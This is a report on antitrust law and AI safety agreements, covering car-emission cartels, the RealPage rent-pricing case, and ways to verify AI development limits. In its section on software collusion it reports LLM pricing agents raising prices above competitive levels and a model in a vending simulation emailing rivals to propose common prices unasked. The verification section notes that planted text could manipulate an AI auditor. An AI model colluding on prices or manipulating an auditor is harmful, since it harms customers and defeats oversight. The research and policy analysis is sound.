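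Fifteen states filed their own complaint the following year. In the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970), they alleged that the carmakers had agreed to install pollution equipment only on a common date. They said the companies agreed in 1961 to keep the crankcase device off cars sold outside California until the 1963 models, although at least some of them had been willing to fit it to the 1962 models. The states also alleged that the companies had agreed to delay an improved version and to restrict publicity about research.

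Customers may have lost little from such a delay, and may even have saved a few dollars per car. The people who breathed the exhaust bore most of the harm. A test based only on prices could therefore have missed that harm, but the sum includes it as a negative value for harm averted. The Justice Department brought its case without estimating the harm. It accused the companies of eliminating competition in pollution equipment, which the Sherman Act covers even if nobody's health suffers.

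No court decided how much harm the alleged agreement had done. According to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (C.D. Cal. 1970), a grand jury investigated for 18 months without returning an indictment, and the parties then negotiated a settlement. The companies refused to admit liability. Private plaintiffs sued too, but they conceded in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* that their case did not concern proof of any specific delay. The fifteen states said that money could not accurately measure the damage to their residents, and asked for an order forcing the companies to speed up their research.

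Companies outside a pact can reveal what its members know. The Justice Department alleged that car executives had called it "technologically impossible" to put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models, and that carmakers did so only because companies outside the industry had developed similar devices. Until then, the carmakers had been the main source of evidence about what they could do. New entrants therefore help outsiders through more than their products, because their success can expose a false claim. A pact that blocks entry also makes its own justification harder to check.

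The European case produced more facts because one of the members confessed. The case concerned systems that inject a urea solution called AdBlue into diesel exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. The European Commission (2021) found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had agreed in June 2009 to use small AdBlue tanks with a range of 10,000 kilometres between refills. They also exchanged estimates of how much AdBlue their cars would use. This assured each company that its rivals would not compete by cleaning exhaust more thoroughly than the law required.

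The cartel lasted until October 2014. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €727 million. The Commission described the case as its first cartel decision based solely on a restriction of technical development, with no price fixing or market sharing, and reduced the fines by 20% for that reason. Like the American authorities, it did not measure the harm, and it did not even determine whether the cars had met or exceeded the legal emission standards.

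Unlike a race-ending agreement, the agreements in these cases slowed competition that was making the product safer. The cases still matter for AI because a single model can increase some risks and reduce others. A model that helps attackers break into computers may also help defenders find flaws first. Developers who agree to delay it may prevent one harm while prolonging another, and an estimate that counts only the harm prevented will overstate the benefit of the delay.

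### Simpler signs

Because harm to outsiders is so hard to estimate, it would help if a court or regulator could find signs in the agreement itself that distinguish a safety pact from a cartel.

One possible test is whether the agreement limits the harmful act, as a ban on dumping waste in a river does, or limits sales, as a minimum price for solvent does. Bootleggers like Sunday closing laws because they limit legal sales but not drinking. The engineering society's code banned price quotations, though its stated worry was bad engineering. The appeals court had invited the society to propose a narrower rule against deceptively low bids.

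This sign works less well for AI, because releasing a model may itself be dangerous. Felstead points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. Courts usually treat agreements to limit output as illegal per se. Abbott is sympathetic to safety cooperation, but he would also deny protection to "naked" agreements on output, which serve no wider joint project. A limit on what developers do internally is easier to defend. If rivals jointly adopted something like Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research, they would restrain a risky activity without directly withholding anything from customers, although later products might still arrive more slowly.

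The carmakers' agreements show the opposite weakness. No one accused either group of using its terms on installation dates or tank sizes to limit how many cars it sold or what it charged for them. An agreement can hurt outsiders without restricting sales if it limits something that protects them.

In a letter about *Case AT.40178* (2021), European Commission officials listed eight kinds of cooperation on the AdBlue system that they saw no reason to investigate further. For example, the carmakers could jointly write minimum quality requirements for parts because each remained free to set stricter ones. They could also standardise the opening through which drivers refill the tank, since that made refilling easier and did not appear to make the system less effective. The agreement on tank sizes differed because it removed the incentive to do better than the minimum. A safety pact should therefore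 set minimum protections and never limit how far its members can exceed them. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) in the smog case similarly barred agreements to delay pollution devices but allowed otherwise lawful joint research on them.

A pause can pass the floor test and still restrict more than it needs to, so it is worth checking whether a less restrictive term would do. Suppose the developers in the example could instead agree to hold back only models that fail a shared danger test, and let the entrant sell anything that passes. This averts harm of 45 and costs users 5, so outsiders gain 40 instead of the 25 they gain from the full pause. The full pause averts another 5 of harm but costs outsiders another 20. Its total is still positive, but most of the rent it produces has nothing to do with safety.

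Justice Blackmun reasoned this way in the engineers' case. In a separate opinion joined by one other justice, he wanted to leave open whether courts could ever count benefits other than competition when judging a profession's rules. He still voted against the engineers because their rule was "grossly overbroad". It stopped a client from consulting several engineers at once even if the client had given them all complete information about the project. The advantage of his approach is that a judge can reject an excessive agreement without first deciding how dangerous the industry is.

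For AI, Felstead describes a narrower design by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and other developers pause work on similar models. They resume once they meet defined safety thresholds. Felstead thinks the legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, and much higher if they sign a formal agreement. Developers can also cooperate without limiting anyone's output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint safety testing, incident reporting and shared computing power for safety work. Members who want a pause should be able to explain why these would not be enough.

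Sometimes the members will have a good explanation. Yandle noted that simple, uniform rules are easier to monitor and enforce, and a total pause is about as simple as a rule can be. If developers could evade the narrower test half the time, it would avert harm of only 22.5, and outsiders would gain 17.5, less than they would from the full pause. Anyone looking for a less restrictive term therefore has to account for cheating, and the members again know the most about it.

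Another possible sign is whether the members would still join if they could not keep the rent. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposed that AI developers promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits, with the threshold set as a share of the world's total output. Its purpose was to spread the gains from AI widely, but a pact could include a similar promise. If a tax took the members' extra 12, members who feared the accident would still have a reason to join, but a group that wanted only the money would lose interest.

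The tax would also help outsiders directly if the government returned the 12 to the public. Their total would rise from 25 to 37 in the first column and from −20 to −8 in the second. Those are the totals an economist gets by counting everybody, so the argument over whose gains matter would largely disappear. Subscribers like those in *Buist v. Anthropic* would have less to complain about, at least if they received the money.

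But willingness to sign is evidence about motive, and the second column is still negative after the tax. Members who sincerely overestimate the danger would sign that pact too. Motives other than immediate profit would also remain, such as the hope of keeping an entrant out until the tax expires. To set the tax correctly, officials would need to know what the members would have earned without the pause, and if they took too much, the members might refuse a pact worth 25 to everyone else. The original windfall clause would hardly affect the decision to sign, because a pact could raise prices for years before anyone's profits reached the threshold.

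### When the members are governments

An agreement between states to limit AI may harm outsiders in ways that can't be priced. Suppose two leading powers ban the most capable systems everywhere except in their own laboratories, then share the resulting medicines and software with other countries for free. The other countries would depend on decisions in which they had no say, and might never be able to catch up. Yet the agreement would look excellent in the table, because nobody would pay more and the danger of a race would fall.

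Citizens of the two powers could lose political influence too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments have served their people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over those roles, a government has less reason to listen to its citizens, even if no one ever seizes power. A pact that reserved advanced AI for governments could speed this up, though it could slow it down if it also limited how governments used AI in policing, administration and war. An unchecked race may also push every government to replace people as fast as it can, so citizens' political influence should be counted among both the possible harms and the possible benefits of a pact.

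For states, the most useful of the simpler signs is probably whether members restrict their own conduct as tightly as they restrict everyone else's. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 falls short of that standard. It counts only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and forbids its other members to acquire such weapons. The treaty may well have prevented wars, which would justify a great deal of inequality. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the other members have had no way to make them do so.

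Sharing the rent does not solve this problem. The payments can make up for higher prices, but a country that depends on them has little leverage if the pact's members stop paying.

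## When does a shared AI intermediary become a hub for collusion?

A shared AI intermediary becomes a hub for collusion when its advice leads rivals to compete less than they would if each had its own adviser. The most worrying intermediaries use one rival's secrets to advise another, or give advice that benefits a client only because the client's rivals get the same advice. A shared intermediary is an adviser, auditor, mediator or software supplier that serves several rivals. A safety evaluator working for every leading AI company would be one, and so is the supplier in the best-known American case on pricing software.

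Lawyers call collusion through a shared intermediary "hub-and-spoke" collusion. Rivals (the spokes) coordinate through a common supplier or customer (the hub) without speaking to each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema manager wrote to eight film distributors, demanding that they make cheaper cinemas charge at least 25 cents for an evening ticket. Each letter named all eight as recipients, so every distributor knew the others had received the same demand. The Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy even though there was no direct proof that the distributors had agreed with one another.

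### How a hub can raise rents

Suppose two landlords own similar buildings. Each fills 210 − 0.2*p* + 0.05*q* apartments, where *p* is the landlord's own monthly rent in dollars and *q* is the rival's. With no running costs, two independent landlords will each charge $600, fill 120 apartments and collect $72,000 a month. A single owner of both buildings would charge $700, fill only 105 apartments in each and collect $73,500 a month from each.

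Now suppose both landlords use the same pricing software and give it their private records. The records help the software estimate how renters respond to rents in both buildings. They also expose secret discounts, since a landlord can advertise $700 and quietly offer a free month, but signed leases show what tenants pay. The software in the rent case collected such figures every night, according to the American Antitrust Institute (2026), a non-profit that promotes competition. Faster detection helps less patient rivals sustain an agreement, as it did for A and B in the repeated game.

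Pooled data can also raise rents without collusion, because a landlord who learns that demand is strong may charge more. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate this "information effect" from a "collusion effect".

The common recommendation is more suspicious. If the software tells both landlords to charge $700, it is giving advice that neither would get from a separate adviser, because each landlord earns more at $600 whatever the other charges. If the other charges $600, a landlord collects $72,000 by matching and $70,000 by charging $700. If the other charges $700, a landlord collects $75,000 by charging $600 and $73,500 by matching. The recommendation therefore benefits both landlords only if both follow it, and each has a financial reason not to.

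A hub may therefore need to apply pressure, but it can raise prices without full compliance. The American Antitrust Institute imagines software that recommends a 20% increase to every landlord in a market, each of whom feels safe adopting 10%. In the two-landlord example, the software would recommend $720 and both landlords would charge $660. Each would collect $73,260, gaining 84% of the extra income available from full coordination. They would also be less tempted to cheat, because the best possible undercut gains about $550 at $660 but about $1,530 at $700. A low acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that a hub is harmless.

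### RealPage

RealPage is the largest American supplier of software that recommends apartment rents. Dozens of tenants sued it after a 2022 ProPublica investigation. The Justice Department and several states sued in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025.

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes how two RealPage products used confidential records from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. RealPage also hosted meetings where, the department alleged, competing landlords discussed pricing strategies. The software would not recommend rents below a lower limit based on competitors' data, but it could recommend rents above its upper limit.

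The government alleged that RealPage made its recommendations harder to reject by pushing landlords to switch on automatic acceptance and by requiring users of its main product to give a business reason for each rejection, separately for every floor plan. ProPublica reports that, according to prosecutors, one landlord began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. RealPage's lawyer said its use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

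Estimates of the effect on rents vary widely. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) put the cost at $70 a month per apartment priced with the software, or 4% of the rent, and $3.8 billion nationally in 2023. The economists calculated the markup that all users of a product would choose if they acted as one landlord, then subtracted the markup they would choose independently. The difference measures the cost of full coordination, but the calculation assumes that coordination happened. RealPage complained of "flawed assumptions", according to Axios' *Landlords' expensive software drives up cost for Richmond renters* (2025).

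Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tested for coordination directly, using rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They found some support for RealPage's defence. During the 2008–2010 recession, buildings that used pricing software cut rents and filled more apartments than similar buildings that didn't. In the recovery, buildings with the software raised rents faster and had more vacancies.

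But where more of the neighbourhood used the same software, the software's users charged more and filled fewer apartments, which better responses to the market alone can't explain. Calder-Wang and Kim then found that a model in which users of the same software maximised their joint profit fitted better than one in which each maximised its own. They found no significant sign of coordination between users of rival products. They estimated the extra markup at $25 a month on about 4.2 million apartments, though slides by Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) from the same month give $53. The lower figure comes to more than $1.2 billion a year.

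The gain from coordination also depends on how full the buildings are. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol point out in an article carried by PYMNTS that a landlord whose building is nearly full can't take many tenants from a rival who raises the rent. These landlords already weren't competing very hard, so coordination adds less. This could explain why the $25 estimate is so small.

### The settlement

A federal judge had approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage by 19 May 2026, as Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported. RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing. The terms deal with all three parts of the mechanism:

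- **Data:** When the software recommends a rent, it can generally use only the landlord's own records and public information. RealPage can train its models on other private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. Its existing models can't use geographical detail finer than a state, and new ones can't use any below the national level.
- **Recommendations:** If the software can go above its upper limit by some percentage, it must be able to go below its lower limit by the same percentage. The landlord chooses the percentage.
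- **Pressure:** RealPage can't require or reward acceptance, and each landlord decides how automatic acceptance works in its own buildings.

RealPage will pay for a monitor to check its compliance for three years, and the government can inspect the software's code. The settlement lasts seven years, but the government can end it after four.

The American Antitrust Institute doubts that these terms are enough, mainly because RealPage can still give all its clients the same pricing rules. In the two-landlord example, software with no access to private lease data could still recommend $720 to both landlords. The institute also thinks RealPage could use current public data to make up for the age of its private data. And it reads the terms as letting the software use private information that a landlord has gathered about competitors and entered. The department says RealPage may not pass such information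 on to other landlords, but the information could still affect the rents of the landlord who entered it.

The government has also imposed terms on the software's users. Willow Bridge manages more than 240,000 apartments for many different owners, so it could act as a small hub itself. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains that Willow Bridge can't pool those owners' private data to set rents, even in its own software. It also can't agree with a competing manager to use a particular pricing product. If it buys software from someone else, it must accept a monitor unless the supplier certifies that the product follows the rules.

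### The state laws

Several states have passed their own laws, summarised in Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*. Connecticut has banned software that uses competitors' private data to advise landlords on rents or vacancies, but still allows reports of aggregated past rents that make no recommendations. New Jersey's law, which takes effect in July 2027, also covers residential rents. New York prohibits landlords from using software that performs a "coordinating function" in setting rents, according to Baker McKenzie's *Connecticut Passes State Antitrust Statute* (2026). RealPage is challenging the New York law as a violation of free speech, and the case was still in dispute in April 2026 (Dixon, *NY, RealPage Spar Over Justices' Conversion Therapy Ruling*, 2026).

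California's AB 325 covers any method, in any industry, that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence "a price or commercial term". This includes public data, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Using or distributing such a method is illegal if it is part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or if someone coerces another person into adopting its recommendations. Legislators dropped an earlier plan to ban algorithms that rely on private competitor data, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025).

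This wording could cause trouble for a safety evaluator that compares models from several Californian developers and recommends when each should release its next one. A release date might well count as a commercial term, and a penalty for ignoring a recommendation might count as coercion, which the law doesn't define.

### When the software itself colludes

Pricing programs can also keep prices high without any hub. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed this in 2020 with Q-learning, a simple method in which a program learns by trial and error what each action tends to earn. In a simulated market, the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they couldn't communicate and hadn't been instructed to cooperate. When the researchers made one program undercut its rival, the rival retaliated, and both then gradually returned to high prices. But the learning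 took hundreds of thousands of rounds, which would be impractical for most real firms.

Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu's study of German petrol stations, the source of the 28% rise in margins mentioned earlier, suggested that something similar could happen in a real market. Stations with no local competitor did not raise their margins after adopting the software. If the software had merely improved pricing, their margins should have risen too. In markets with competitors, margins rose only where every station had adopted it.

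Language models need much less practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices over 300 rounds. The agents could see the market's history and their own earlier notes, and they soon reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes to the instructions changed how high prices rose, and the agents often wrote in their notes about wanting to avoid price wars.

The Vending-Bench episode of February 2026 was closer to an ordinary cartel. Andon Labs, which runs this simulation of vending-machine businesses, had told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to maximise its bank balance. The model emailed its competitors to propose common prices, and they raised theirs. The evidence is anecdotal, but it shows that a capable model may propose price-fixing without being asked.

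*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how easily this kind of collusion breaks down. The researchers ran repeated pricing games between agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open model from early 2025. Each agent was shown its own price, sales and profit, but not how demand worked. The researchers made agents patient or short-sighted by telling them to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period. They also varied how much the agents could see of their competitors' past prices.

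| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more data and one with less | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
| Two patient agents, one on a larger model | 21% |
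| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience, data or type of algorithm weakened collusion, but a difference in model size hardly mattered. The larger model led and the smaller one followed, which slowed their convergence on a high price but didn't prevent it. Adding a third seller didn't help customers either, though this may be partly because the competitive price, the baseline for these percentages, usually falls with more sellers.

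Keppo and colleagues see the result on unequal data as support for the government's theory in the RealPage case. The support is rather indirect, because they gave one seller less data than the other, whereas the settlement takes competitors' private data away from everyone. Their results also provide little evidence about two language models from different companies. A Q-learning program can't interpret the signals in a language model's prices, but another language model probably could.

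### A safety evaluator as a hub

An evaluator or mediator that serves every leading AI company would be in RealPage's position, with access to rivals' secrets and influence over what each does. The evaluators Amodei proposed would have access like an employee's, so they might see unreleased models, launch plans and computing budgets. The White House Accord leaves each company to hire its own outside auditor, so several could hire the same one.

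Whether a hub pressures its members to comply is a poor test of whether the hub is harmful. The RealPage settlement protects renters by leaving landlords free to ignore the software, but companies that could ignore a failed safety test would have no reason to trust each other's restraint. Willow Bridge is also barred from agreeing with a competitor to use the same product. That rule would be just as ill-suited to safety coordination, where the purpose may be to agree on a common evaluator.

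Another test is whether an adviser with only one client would give the same advice. This can detect coordination, but only the subject of the advice shows whether the coordination is desirable. The $700 recommendation fails the test, but so does a mediator that persuades rivals to stop racing, because in the payoff table for A and B, each earns more by pressing on, whatever the other does. Advice about containing a dangerous model is easier to defend than advice about subscription prices, while advice about release dates could help end a race or help rivals collude.

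The test for leaked secrets works better. The tester keeps company A's file the same, changes company B's, and runs the evaluator again. If the evaluator's advice to A changes, A may be able to learn something about B. For example, an evaluator that knows from B's file that B's next model is months away might tell A there is no hurry. A could then weaken competition by putting off improvements that customers would otherwise have received. If B's model were almost ready and the evaluator didn't offer that reassurance, A might guess why and cut its own testing short, which could restart a race.

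But some dependence on B's secrets is unavoidable. In the coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett describe, when one developer's model fails a test, other developers pause work on similar models. The evaluator should send them only an agreed signal to stop a given type of work, without B's launch plans or commercial data, though even that signal reveals that a similar model failed a test.

Running every company's delegate on the same model adds another risk, because the delegates may reason alike even if they share no data. Giving one company a smaller version of the model would probably not help, judging by Keppo and colleagues' results. But mixing incompatible systems could make a safety agreement harder to reach, since similar reasoning may help rivals sustain both safety agreements and collusion. It seems better to let companies share a model for safety negotiations but not use it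 to set prices.

The hub's incentives depend partly on who owns it. A developer that owned the evaluator could gain access to its rivals' secrets. If the developers owned it jointly, the evaluator would have a reason to favour restraint that raised their profits, even if it made no one safer. A chip supplier such as Nvidia, as owner, would already know a good deal about its customers' plans. A public body would have less commercial interest in the outcome, but its government might want the secrets for military programmes. Whoever owns the evaluator, the companies must not be able to buy its verdict through the fees they pay.

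### Which remedies carry over

Willow Bridge's data separation requirement is the one that best applies to an evaluator. Willow Bridge must keep different owners' data apart even though it works for all of them, and an evaluator could keep each developer's files in a separate system with separate staff. The evaluator should also refuse material it doesn't need, such as customer lists. These measures would not stop it from giving every developer the same harmful rule, so someone would still have to check the rules.

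Old data are less useful. RealPage's 12-month limit makes sense because most American leases last about a year. In AI, a year-old test may cover a model that its developer has since replaced. An evaluation therefore needs recent safety results, but its commercial figures could be a year old or left out without harming it.

Publishing only an average conceals little when few companies contribute to it. If an evaluator publishes the average for two developers, each can use its own figure to work out the other's exactly. With four, each can work out the average of its three rivals. US antitrust agencies' guidance on health-care surveys, withdrawn in 2023, treated exchanges of prices and wages as generally safe if the data were more than three months old, came from at least five providers, and gave no provider more than a quarter of the weight. A survey of frontier AI developers could easily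 fail the last two conditions.

The evidence for competing intermediaries is better, since Calder-Wang and Kim found coordination among users of the same product but not between users of different ones. One auditor serving six companies links all 15 pairs of rivals, while two auditors serving three companies each would link only six pairs. But mergers can undo this. After RealPage bought its main competitor in December 2017, more than 95% of landlords using such software were its customers, although the two systems stayed separate for some time. Competition between safety evaluators would also let companies look for the most lenient one. A common public test would limit that, especially if a regulator assigned the evaluators.

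Someone should also audit the intermediary. The Justice Department's right to inspect RealPage's code would be much less useful if the adviser were a large language model, because reading the code would not reveal how the model advises people. Auditors would learn more from the altered-file test, repeated many times because a language model's answers can vary even when nothing has changed. They could also examine market results, as the American Antitrust Institute wants the department to do with rents. But Calder-Wang and Kim had 15 years of data on thousands of buildings, and a market with a handful of developers that replace their products every few months offers no comparable data.

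## Can verification reveal compliance and nothing else?

For a few simple claims, such as which AI model wrote a reply, verification can already reveal compliance and almost nothing else. Nobody can yet do the same for a promise to limit training. Even perfect verification would not prevent collusion, because a cartel's members also want to know whether their rivals are keeping to the agreement.

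Suppose developers A and B promise not to train a model above a certain size until its predecessor has passed a danger test. Under narrow verification, A would learn only whether B had kept the promise. If this worked, rivals could check each other without a shared evaluator who reads everyone's files and might leak them.

### Proving a claim without showing the evidence

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without giving them any other information. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s, according to Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015).

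Suppose Ann wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that one of two otherwise identical balls is red and the other green. Ben holds a ball in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, and either swaps the balls or doesn't. When he brings them out, Ann says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and would be right ten times in a row less than once in 1,000 attempts. After ten correct answers, Ben can be nearly certain that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

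Arms inspectors have a similar problem when a country promises to dismantle a warhead. They need to confirm that the warhead is real without learning its secret design. One solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the object and displays only a pass or a fail. The host country has to trust that the device won't leak the measurements, and the inspectors have to trust that nobody has rigged it to display a pass. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston) notes that both kinds of assurance are hard to get. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Barak, Glaser and Goldston, 2014) shows how inspectors could avoid recording the secret at all.

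Slides by Glaser and Goldston (2015) set out the procedure:

1. The host secretly preloads arrays of bubble detectors with a "negative" of the image that neutrons would make of a reference warhead, which both sides accept as genuine.
2. The inspector chooses at random which array to place behind the reference warhead and which behind the object under test.
3. Neutrons pass through each item and add its image to the negative. If the object matches the reference, the two cancel out and every detector shows about the same count, so the inspector learns nothing about the warhead's shape.

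A host with a fake could preload one array with a negative that matches the fake, but couldn't know where the inspector would put that array, so the trick would fail half the time. Glaser and Goldston put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

In simulations, Barak and colleagues could reliably detect a host who had removed material from the test object. Two years later, *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated the method with real neutrons and detectors that contain no electronics to hack. The procedure only shows that two objects match, so inspectors still need another way to establish that the reference object is genuine, such as picking it themselves from a deployed missile.

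### Checking models and chips

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system called FlashProve that does something similar for AI models. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment to a model, which, like a sealed envelope, fixes the model without disclosing it. The provider can then prove that this model produced a given reply. If the committed model has passed tests by outside evaluators, users can confirm that it is the one they are getting.

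Until recently, such proofs were too slow to be practical. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reported that zero-knowledge checks took thousands of times as much computing as running a language model normally. Anthropic's FlashProve prototype takes about 72 times as much computing per chip, or 94 times under the heaviest load, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). In a test on an open model with 400 billion parameters, checking a reply of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) took 17 seconds. Anthropic doesn't promise that the published theory, the formally checked protocol and the running code all match.

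A 72-fold overhead rules out proving every reply, but a checker could demand proofs for a random sample after the provider has answered. If the provider had secretly used another model for 1% of its replies, a checker who sampled 500 would have a more than 99% chance of detecting it.

Anthropic suggests that these proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. But such limits mostly concern training, and FlashProve covers only the use of a finished model. *AViD Workshop 2026*, which summarizes a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, lists evidence about training as a direction for future research. Two groups at the workshop discussed zero-knowledge proofs of how much computation a training run had used.

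Secure hardware offers cheaper evidence. Some processors measure a program as it loads and sign the measurement, which a remote checker can compare with that of the agreed program. This could show that a developer ran the agreed danger test unaltered. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the checker has to trust the chip's designer and whoever manages its keys, and current secure chips give limited protection against physical tampering. They are also typically impractical for training or running the largest models. American companies might accept these conditions, but China would have little reason to trust an American chip designer.

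Inspectors could also verify a limit on training by comparing the training runs a developer declares with the total work its data centre did. Trusted computers would repeat parts of the runs to check the declarations, and power meters would show roughly how much work the centre did. Suppose a centre has 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses 40% of that capacity for 30 days. It performs about 10²⁵ operations. If the developer can account for only 6 × 10²⁴, inspectors should ask about the rest.

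Power readings appeal to rivals worried about leaks because they reveal little about a model's design, but they are imprecise. In this example, a 10% error could hide a run of 10²⁴ operations. Repeating a run is also difficult to do exactly, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results.

### Letting an evaluator see everything

The AI auditor that Forethought proposes for confidential monitoring is in effect an information barrier with a language model inside. The inspected company needs proof that the operator erased its data after the audit, and its rival needs proof that the right auditor ran. The company could also plant text in its files to manipulate the auditor, and the rival couldn't spot this without reading the files itself. At the AViD workshop, Koen van der Veen of OpenMined described a simpler arrangement for fixed tests, in which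 the developer doesn't hand over its model and the evaluator doesn't hand over its private test questions.

Human evaluators are further along. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment on pace and compared them to supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

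METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has gone furthest in trying this. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held some 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on training, staffing and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, and Anthropic can require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*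 (2026).

Under this arrangement, the public and Anthropic's rivals get only conclusions, but the evaluators see commercially sensitive information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) evaluated three of those rivals, Google, Meta and OpenAI, as well as Anthropic. To prevent leaks, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about a developer's unreleased models, which they refer to by codename, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

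These are sensible precautions, but METR wrote them itself. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they evaluate, but a commercial partner can have other reasons to stay on good terms with them.

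### Which methods work now

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews to review methods states could use to check each other. It found that methods relying on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Parties could probably get around methods built into chips or attached to them until researchers made substantial progress. The table combines the paper's findings with later developments.

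| Method | Who sees the secrets | State of development in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Nobody | Prototype for replies, research aim for training |
| Secure hardware | Nobody, if the chip resists attack | Available on some chips, impractical for the largest models |
| Power sensors and devices that intercept data between chips | Whoever controls the computers that analyse the data | Early research |
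| AI auditor | The auditor, until the operator erases its data | Proposal |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators | In use at Anthropic |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Whoever hears the account | Ready to use |

The verification methods that are ready now also reveal the most besides compliance. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. That is encouraging for governments that want to limit AI soon, but companies that allowed such access would give inspectors the kind of information that competition authorities least want rivals to share. The choice between acting soon and revealing less may get easier if other methods improve as quickly as proofs of replies did in 2026.

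### How a correct answer can mislead

The most serious failure would be to miss activity that a member never declares. A developer could prove that every model in its declared data centres complied with the agreement while training another elsewhere. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate task. Inspectors would have to account for the use of known data centres and look for hidden ones, with help from whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and satellite images. Baker and colleagues' proposals cover only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. This limit spares small developers the intrusion, but inspectors could miss a dangerous project if better algorithms reduced the number of chips it needed.

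A member can also learn a secret by asking a series of questions, even if no single answer would reveal it. Suppose A knows that B's largest training run used between 0 and 1,024 units of computing. A asks whether it used more than 512, then keeps halving the remaining range. After ten yes-or-no answers, A knows the figure to within one unit. Members can prevent this by fixing the questions in advance and limiting how often anyone may ask them. Even a fixed question reveals some information over time, since the month in which B stops reporting a pause is a clue to its next launch.

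Pooling the answers does little to hide each member's when there are few members, just as an average hides little when few companies contribute to it. Japan's competition authority refused to let the only two titanium sponge producers exchange even industry totals, from which each could have worked out the other's figure (cited in *Information exchange in cartels*). Likewise, if two developers have a pact and learn only that "someone" has broken the terms, the one that complied knows it was the other.

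A "broken" answer is likely to reveal more than a "kept" one, because the accused member will want to defend itself and the others will want details. The warhead procedure has the same weakness, because a failed match leaves an image of how the object differs from the reference.

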